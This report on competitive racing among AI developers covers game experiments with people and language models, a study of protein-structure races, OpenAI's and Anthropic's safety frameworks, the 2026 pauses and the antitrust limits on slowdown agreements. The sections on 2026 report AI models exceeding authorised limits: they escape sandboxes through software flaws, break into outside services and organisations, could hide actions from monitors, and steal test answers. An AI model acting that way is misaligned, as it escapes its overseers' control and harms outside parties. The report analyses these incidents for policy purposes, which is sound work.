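A rival's last move predicted people's choices better than the risk did. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a safe move would have a 70% chance after an unsafe one. But the last move may partly reflect everything that happened earlier in the race. In an analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the estimated effect fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

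Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, which Domingos and Han attribute to a fear of falling behind. The statistical support for this is weaker. In their fullest model, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter if both players had just been safe. But if the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, being further ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices.

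The rules of the game also offer a simpler explanation than fear. A player who loses can't suffer a setback, so anyone who expects to lose can choose Unsafe without worrying about a setback and earn an extra 1.4 points a round. An AI developer that is behind would not have this protection if an accident could ruin it whether or not it won the race.

Before the race, participants showed their attitude to risk by choosing one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were not clearly more likely to be unsafe in the race. This might mean that appointing cautious executives would do little to slow a race, but a choice between gambles worth pennies is a poor guide to how someone would treat the risk of a catastrophe.

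### From volunteers to company boards

The experiment shows that ordinary people often match a rival's risky move, even when they could lose their winnings. The findings about the rival's move and about falling behind are tentative, because Domingos and Han looked for them only after their registered predictions failed. Every participant also had a rival, so we can't tell how many of the unsafe choices were due to competition. Some people might have chosen Unsafe just as often playing alone, for the extra points.

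A company board has far more at stake than £2 and can take weeks to decide, with advice from lawyers and safety staff. The participants had two minutes per choice and would never meet their rival again. They couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or ask a government to step in. Any of these differences could make a board more careful than the participants were. But a board also answers to investors who may want it to win, and the prize could be large enough to outweigh its caution.

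Boards also know less than the participants, who after every round saw their rival's last move, its progress and the exact risk. Boards that tried to match their rivals would often have to guess.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Domingos and Han also worked on this study. The models chose Unsafe at very different rates in the first five rounds:

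| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

Several models responded to the risk more strongly than people did. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, but 72% of the time at 60% and 54% at 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This pattern scores more points when both players behave alike, since two unsafe players average 61.2 points at 10% and 6.8 at 90%, compared with 59 for two safe players. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk, choosing Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every level.

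A model could match people's average without playing like them. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next one. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's choices, and also the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's. It appeared to influence Claude Opus 5 too, but only because both copies of the model were responding to the same risk level and so usually made the same choice.

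People's play also varied much more than the models' did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. The human games included all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fit just three. A simple computer program given only five rounds could identify 97% of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's games but only 33% of the human games, because different people played like different models.

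The models' behavior depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues described the executive in charge of the company in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In the models tested this way, changing the description from most to least cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's average rate of unsafe choices stayed between 49% and 62%, whichever gamble they had preferred.

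It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers gave a detailed test to a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model can therefore give sensible-looking answers without keeping track of who is winning. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but Pham and colleagues don't report the same test for them.

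These results are weak evidence of how boards behave. A language model has no money to lose and no shareholders, and a sentence in its instructions can change its choices in this game. The results would matter more if companies let such models advise them on when to release a product, because the advice might depend more on how someone worded the question than on what competitors were doing.

### Races with three to five companies

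Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four or five copies of the same model, but only with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. The prize stayed at 100 points and tied leaders shared it, so being unsafe is more tempting in larger groups. If five safe companies tie, each gets 20 points of the prize, but if only one is unsafe, it can win all 100.

The game's formulas show how much the temptation grows if every company sticks to one action. The second column below gives the maximum risk under which a company gains by being unsafe when all the others are safe. The last two columns show how often the models chose Unsafe:

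| Companies | Being unsafe pays if the maximum risk is below | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 22% | 84% |

With two companies, the corresponding limit is 0.515. Both models were most unsafe with four companies, and GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changed between three and five, so the models didn't become steadily less safe as this limit rose.

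GPT-5.4-nano had been unsafe only about 55% of the time against a single rival, but the study can't show how much of the difference between two-company and larger races was due to the added rivals. The two-company races came from a separate set of runs. Adding companies also lengthened the instructions and changed the income from each round. Two safe companies earn 1 point each per round, for example, while five safe companies each lose 0.2. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

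One model's choices varied with its position in the race. Without any description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described an executive who liked risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading or tied and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because unsafe companies move faster, so those that take many risks tend to become the leaders. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from the human races how being ahead or behind affects a person's next choice.

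### Scientists who race to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied a real race among scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and build a model of the protein's atoms from the results. Spending longer on the crystals and the model usually gives a more accurate structure, but another laboratory may publish first.

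Coming second moderately reduces the recognition a scientific team gets. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, projects that come second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers get 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers.

Hill and Stein's data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists have deposited structures since 1971. They narrowed 128,876 structures down to 20,434, keeping only the first structure of each protein. To measure quality, they combined three scores that the archive calculates or checks itself, so scientists can't improve them by describing their work more favorably. The first score reflects how much detail the X-ray data show, the second how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside while building it, and the third how many of the model's angles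 are physically implausible.

Hill and Stein also estimated how important each protein looked beforehand, by predicting how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared projects near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th):

| | Less important projects | More important projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in a late-stage race with another team | About 6% | About 10% |
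| Time from X-ray data to submission | About 1.8 years | About 1.6 years |
| Quality | | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

A fall of 0.7 standard deviations would take a structure of average quality into roughly the bottom quarter, so the structures that scientists most wanted were among the least accurate when they first came out.

The gap in quality shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein accounted for the size of each protein, in case important proteins were simply harder to work with. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when they compared projects led by the same senior scientist, although the difference in speed was then no longer statistically significant.

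Stronger evidence comes from publicly funded groups whose task was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less reason to worry about being first. The quality of their structures fell less as the importance of the protein rose, and they spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others. If difficulty alone explained the drop in quality, it should have been just as large for these groups. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because they tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins.

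Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they expected more competition. Survey answers can differ from behavior, but these agree with the archive data.

Later teams made up for most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment at a cost of about $120,000. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 on improving on first teams' work in this way.

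In some ways, this study is better evidence about boards than the games are. The scientists' careers depended on the outcome, their projects lasted months or years and, like AI developers, they usually couldn't see how far their rivals had got. The comparison with government-funded groups also suggests that people with the same tools rush less when being first matters less to them.

A laboratory that publishes a poor structure doesn't put its rivals in danger, so the study can't show whether scientists would have slowed down if their mistakes could have ruined everyone in the field, including themselves. An AI company's board might be more careful for that reason, or it might rush more because its prize is far larger than a fifth of a paper's citations. Unlike the biologists, the company might also be unable to repair a mistake afterward.

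## What competing firms have done

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises that depend on what other developers do, so we can compare those promises with the best responses in the game-theoretic models. Their conduct is harder to interpret, because outsiders know about most of it only from company statements and from news reports that rely on unnamed insiders, and because a company may pause out of concern for everyone's safety or just to repair something.

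### A promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stages of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

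In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is a low-enmity firm's best response to a careful rival. If OpenAI withdrew, the rival's lead would also widen, so the rival could be more careful.

The promise left a lot to OpenAI's judgment, including whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI. It also applied only if the rival got close before OpenAI did, so two firms equally close to AGI could both have made this promise and still raced each other to AGI.

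By April 2026, OpenAI had published new principles that no longer included the Charter's promise to step aside for another developer, according to Euronews (2026). Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. If many firms end up with similar systems, OpenAI has less reason to step aside for any of them. But the new principles don't cover the case the Charter was written for, in which one careful developer is about to build AGI first.

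### Lowering safeguards after a rival does

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for preventing severe harm from its models. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have them during development.

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full text of the *Preparedness Framework* allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival did, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

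The best response under this clause is to lower safeguards part of the way toward a careless rival's level. Suppose we rate safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's are at 8 when a rival releases a similar system at 3. OpenAI could then go down to 4, but not to 3. If every developer had this clause, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, because each would need a less careful rival to justify doing so. But one developer without such a rule could lead all the others to lower their safeguards most of the way to its level.

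The condition about overall risk might not prevent this. Suppose the rival's release already carries a 10% chance of severe harm, and OpenAI's weaker safeguards would add half a percentage point. OpenAI could reasonably call that insignificant, but four firms reasoning the same way would add two points between them.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that its own safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is plausible for misuse, since a terrorist will choose whichever model is easiest to exploit. It is less convincing for models that escape their developer's control, because one company's escaped model doesn't make another's any less harmful.

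### How Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. As written, the commitment required Anthropic to be cautious whatever its rivals did, although the company had always been able to revise the policy.

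Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It blamed a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

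Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reported.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on rivals. They apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

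| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
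| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Close competitors, with at least one that may not be safe | No promise to delay |

The last row covers what the other three leave out and isn't in Anthropic's own list. It is probably the most likely situation, because the leading American developers are so closely matched.

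The first two rows resemble the leader's strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: wait for a rival to catch up, then match its pace. The second row also describes the best response in an assurance game. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single developer it distrusts releases it from the promise.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic feared that if a careful developer paused, careless ones would overtake it. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. It changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, which fits Askell and colleagues' definition of a collective action problem. The policy change is better evidence for the theory than an executive's remark in an interview, because the company put its reason in a formal policy and acted on it.

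The timing suggests another motive, though. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have brought stricter requirements under the old policy. A firm may find a promise easy to keep until it is about to become burdensome, and competition is then a respectable reason for dropping it. Both motives could have been at work, since a delay hurts a firm more when it has rivals.

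Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe also depends on how careful it is compared with its rivals. In Gan's model, where the three firms are equally careful, the risk falls if one of them almost stops its capability research. The risk would rise only if the firm that slowed down were much safer than those that replaced it, or if its safety research suffered badly. Anthropic may be right about itself, but every firm that thinks it is the most careful can make the same argument for continuing.

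Anthropic has since softened the policy a little. In April it clarified that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and a later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its promises don't cover. A rival can't rely on either statement, because Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

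The later version also requires more people to accept an argument much like the one in OpenAI's clause before Anthropic can rely on it. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the fact that other developers' systems already create similar risks, the chief executive can't approve it without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

### Shorter tests and a "code red"

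According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Press accounts at the time described testers who had only days to examine a new model, down from months, and who blamed the pressure to release quickly. If the testers were right, this is the clearest known case of an AI company cutting back safety work to keep pace with competitors.

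OpenAI's announcement of the framework suggests a more innocent explanation. The company wrote that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. An automated test may find in an afternoon problems that once took a person several weeks to find. But people still have to look for dangers that no automated test covers, and that work is harder to speed up. Competition could also reduce testing indirectly. If a company releases a new version every two months because its rivals do, a six-month review no longer fits the schedule, even if nobody decides to cut it.

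In early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. According to news reports, he put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model on 11 December.

This resembles Grossman and Shapiro's patent race, in which a leader works harder once a follower catches up. The memo is good evidence that Google's progress changed what OpenAI worked on, and perhaps when it released its next model, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped any tests. The company could have moved staff from advertising to ChatGPT without changing its safety work, and a model that was ready ten days later must have been nearly finished when Altman wrote the memo.

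### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

Several firms slowed down on their own in 2026, starting with OpenAI, so competition does not always make firms race as hard as they can.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July, Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. In an August post, OpenAI wrote that it had immediately paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code. It said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

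On 7 August, OpenAI then said it would slow the development of GPT-6 Astra, a model that had nothing to do with the breach, until it had the right safeguards for the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's framework required the slowdown, and this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of such abilities. OpenAI did not publicly use the clause that lets it relax its safeguards.

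On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune (2026). The pause was partial, so OpenAI could keep making some progress.

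Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which also noted that neither company was stopping development. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, warned that OpenAI could be "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals didn't (eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*).

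OpenAI clearly kept its place among the leading developers despite its slowdown. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, and said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). That comparison is OpenAI's own claim, and the company might have been further ahead if it hadn't slowed down.

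The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. TechSpot reports estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Out of every 12,000 chips, OpenAI would then use 10,000 to run models and 2,000 to monitor them. The pause lasted two weeks, but monitoring reduces the work OpenAI can do with its chips for as long as it continues, which gives an advantage to any rival that monitors less.

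### Eleven days in September

The next pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, used them to escape and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

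OpenAI published a full account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. A rival that first learned of the restart from it would have found out 22 days late, twice the length of the pause. Even an announced pause may do little to reassure competitors, because they can't tell when it ends.

Outsiders also couldn't fully check the repairs. Earlier in the year, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it relies on in regular use, but the two organizations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

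At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Giving up a nearly finished product was a bigger sacrifice than a short training pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the meantime.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model scored 5.5% higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of AI agents, at a twentieth of the cost. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public that reached the "High" level for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had rejected one model because of its behavior and soon released another that was more dangerous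 by one of the company's own measures, though with more monitoring and stricter filters. If the new model behaves better, the framework worked as it should, but it did little to slow the company.

### Anthropic's and Meta's delays

In a post on 31 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In July, it had admitted that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. Anthropic's pause may already have been underway when it told reporters that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

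Anthropic later put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. This delay is the hardest of those in 2026 to explain as a repair, since Amodei presented it as part of his plan for pacing the industry. It is also longer than OpenAI's September pause. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and was asking Congress to bind its competitors, so it had other reasons to show it was willing to make a sacrifice.

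Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of concerns about safety and security. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. A company can think its own model isn't ready without thinking the race is too fast, and it has nothing to gain from releasing a model that would embarrass it. What Meta may have given up by delaying is hard to judge, because a company could cite caution when a product is late for other reasons.

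### Repairing a breach or reducing a common risk

The firms that paused in 2026 mostly seemed to be responding to their own safety problems rather than to the risk common to the industry. A firm that paused because of the common risk would have reason to do so even if the latest accident had happened at another company, and to stay paused until the whole industry was safer. OpenAI stopped after its own models escaped, worked on its containment, and started again once it had made the repairs. When OpenAI paused, Anthropic said publicly that it had no such problem.

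OpenAI had strong self-interested reasons to act. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them could sue or stop buying its products. Escapes can also spoil training, because a developer can't measure a model's progress if the model breaks out to steal the answers to a test.

A purely selfish firm might make the same choice in Gan's model, where a firm developing at racing speed loses about as much as it gains by delaying alone. Suppose a breach convinces the firm that its development is twice as dangerous as it thought, so that a delay removes twice as much risk. The gain from delaying then doubles, while the loss stays the same. The firm should pause even if its rivals don't, and go back to racing once it has brought the danger back down.

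This doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI also slowed down Astra, which wasn't involved in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described its August measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it also had to prepare for similar developments at other companies. But OpenAI would have had reason to call the measures part of a broader tightening even if they weren't, since raising standards looks better than responding to an accident.

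Employees may also have influenced the companies. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people in the industry saw the pauses at both companies as a direct result of the staff letter on pacing. Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei had signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The letter can't explain OpenAI's first response, which came immediately after the breach, because the breach was one of the incidents that prompted the letter. It may have influenced the later pauses, especially since the companies recruit from the same pool and could lose staff if they seem reckless.

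Fortune described the two companies as competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing down so much that customers leave. This competition can produce real pauses, but it also limits how long they last. A firm gets most of the credit when it announces a pause, and the longer the pause lasts, the more customers it risks losing. The length of OpenAI's pauses is consistent with this explanation, but also with the company simply working fast.

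Because each of these pauses was short or partial and the firms stayed close together, none shows what a firm would do if caution meant losing the race. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in February that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Later events show that a company can do so for days or weeks, but it is still unknown whether one could do so for the months or years that Gan's common rule would require.

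### Rivalry among Chinese developers

Chinese companies also react to each other's releases. In January 2025, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of the country was on holiday. DeepSeek, a smaller Chinese developer, had released its widely praised R1 model nine days earlier, and Alibaba advertised Qwen2.5-Max as better than a DeepSeek model that predated R1. The timing suggests that Alibaba was in a hurry. Competition from DeepSeek is the most obvious reason, though American models were competing for the same attention.

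The pressure to answer a rival quickly is therefore probably not unique to the United States. But Alibaba's timing can't show whether competition has made Chinese developers less careful because, like OpenAI's code red, it is evidence of the speed of a release and not of the testing that preceded it.

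## Agreements between firms and rules that bind them all

Each company that paused in 2026 decided alone, so its rivals were free to carry on. An agreement can change a rival's best response by changing what the rival expects others to do, or what it loses by racing. To do this, the agreement has to define a limit, provide a way to check whether each firm has kept to it, penalize breaches, and include every firm able to take the lead.

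### Four tests for an agreement

A promise simply to slow down is too vague. If one firm lengthens its tests from four weeks to five while another halves its training, both may think they have kept the promise, but the firm that gave up more will probably think its rival cheated.

Developers could limit the computing power in a training run, the share of their chips that goes to capability research, or how soon a new model may help build the next one. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but a firm with a better training method can advance quickly without using more of it. A limit on what models can do addresses the danger more directly, but it depends on tests that may miss some abilities.

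Better inspection allows smaller penalties. In Gan's example, a firm whose two rivals go slowly expects to gain $65 billion by racing instead of going slowly too, so the penalty for racing must cost it more than that on average. If inspectors would catch nine cheaters in ten, a penalty of about $72 billion would be enough. If they would catch only half, it would have to exceed $130 billion, which is more than the $100 billion value of the firm's existing business. An agreement could also make a cheater stop until its rivals caught up, which would remove its head start without a fine.

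An agreement to pause can leave out firms that are far behind. If the leaders pause for three months, a developer that was a year behind will still be nine months behind when they restart. A developer only two months behind would take the lead, so the others would have little reason to sign without it.

### The July letter and Amodei's plan

The staff letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", left most of the work of coordinating a slowdown to governments. Its signatories called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Employees can't bind a company by signing a letter, even if some of them are executives. But the letter may have changed what senior people at rival firms expected of each other, because they could see that the others had publicly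 supported a slowdown too.

Amodei's September essay was more specific. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the essay sets out three steps. In the first, independent evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on development. The third extends this to other governments, with international inspections.

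The limits in the second step could be checkpoints. For example, once a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it met agreed safety standards before developing it further or releasing it. Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power used in training, the kinds of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

The other executives endorsed only part of the plan. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, Levine (2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the three endorsed "variations" of the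 proposal. None of the three named a limit on speed, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need one.

Measured against the four tests, the proposals compare as follows:

| | July letter | Embedded evaluators | Coordination between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | Left to governments | None | Checkpoints or caps on training |
| **Showing compliance** | Left to governments | Evaluators inside each company | Evaluators could check the limits |
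| **Cost of a breach** | Left to governments | Mainly bad publicity | Depends on a contract or a law |
| **Leading firms included** | Staff of at least four, but no company is bound | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed | All five, if they join |

Evaluators and agreed limits could together pass the first two tests. The other two are harder for a voluntary agreement to pass, because a firm that expects to gain by racing can refuse to sign or agree only to a trivial penalty. Amodei's later call for a law addresses both problems. He also recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for new frontier models, which is a more precise limit.

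### What evaluators could verify

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Under his plan, an organization such as METR would check whether a company followed its safety procedures, report incidents as they happened and judge whether its models behaved as intended. Evaluators with this much access could probably also detect a secret training run long before a rival could, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

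Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, but they have not agreed on a pace of development for the evaluators to check. If an evaluator found that one company had doubled its capability research in a month, that company would have broken no promise to its rivals. Evaluators' findings may still reassure competitors that a company is careful, and so make them less afraid of letting it win.

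Invited evaluators also have less power than bank supervisors, who work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct. An invited evaluator can only report, and may have to leave if the company withdraws the invitation. A company about to break an agreement would have a strong reason to restrict access first, so its rivals would do well to treat any loss of access as a warning, and an agreement could count it as a breach.

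Holland & Knight notes that competitors don't need to coordinate to use evaluators, since each company can give them access on its own. The legal difficulties begin when firms use the evaluators to enforce a promise they have made to each other.

### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and the Supreme Court interprets this to cover only unreasonable restraints. A company that slows down by itself hasn't made an agreement, even if it hopes others will follow. If five companies promise each other to slow down, they have made one, and a court then has to decide whether it restrains trade unreasonably.

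Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, whatever the firms' reasons. Rival bakeries that agree to bake fewer loaves, for example, can't defend the agreement by showing that people eat too much bread.

AI developers compete partly by improving their models, so an agreement to slow down resembles a limit on output. Customers get less than competition would have given them. Nicholas Felstead, a specialist in antitrust and AI, argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a formal agreement to pause might therefore be illegal per se.

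Courts have ruled against such agreements even when the parties had good intentions. Holland & Knight cites a 1990 case in which lawyers who defended poor people in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. Higher pay might have given their clients a better defense, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se.

Even the rule of reason might not protect an agreement to slow AI development. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous in a particular industry, although they might be more lenient if the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders.

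Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause effective also make it legally risky. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on who commits to what:

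| Version of the scheme | Legal risk | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm decides for itself whether to pause | Low | Small, because nobody has to follow |
| Each firm has a contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate | Larger, because one firm's failed test can stop the others |
| The firms promise each other to pause | High | Largest, if they can detect and punish breaches |

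Written commitments, inspections and penalties give each firm evidence that its rivals will stop, but they would also give a court evidence of an agreement between competitors and its exact terms.

Damages add to the risk, because successful plaintiffs in a private antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Suppose 20 million people each pay $20 a month for a year, and a court finds that an illegal agreement made the service worth 10% less to them. Their losses would be $480 million, and the award would be $1.44 billion. Each firm in the agreement could be liable for the whole sum. The largest developers can afford that, but Felstead argues that the prospect of years in court could deter them even from cooperation that a judge would eventually allow.

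### How safety cooperation differs

Companies can cooperate on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Two developers might share a method for detecting when a model tries to escape its test environment, while each still decides when to release its own products. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to view joint safety research with independent timetables very differently from a promise to slow down together.

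American antitrust agencies made a similar distinction for cybersecurity in 2014, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. They said companies were unlikely to violate the law by sharing technical information about threats and defenses if they designed the exchange properly. The policy doesn't cover discussions of prices, output or business plans, so it offers little protection to firms that want to coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

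The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also protects some cooperation. Courts must judge qualifying research and production ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit any damages they owe to actual losses rather than triple that amount. A joint laboratory for studying how models deceive their users could qualify.

The Act gives much weaker protection to a pacing agreement. Its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a limit on capability research would. The Act also covers organizations that develop technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight calls the protection from such laws partial.

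Companies can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review*, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favorable reply would reduce the risk of a federal case, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department could still change its mind.

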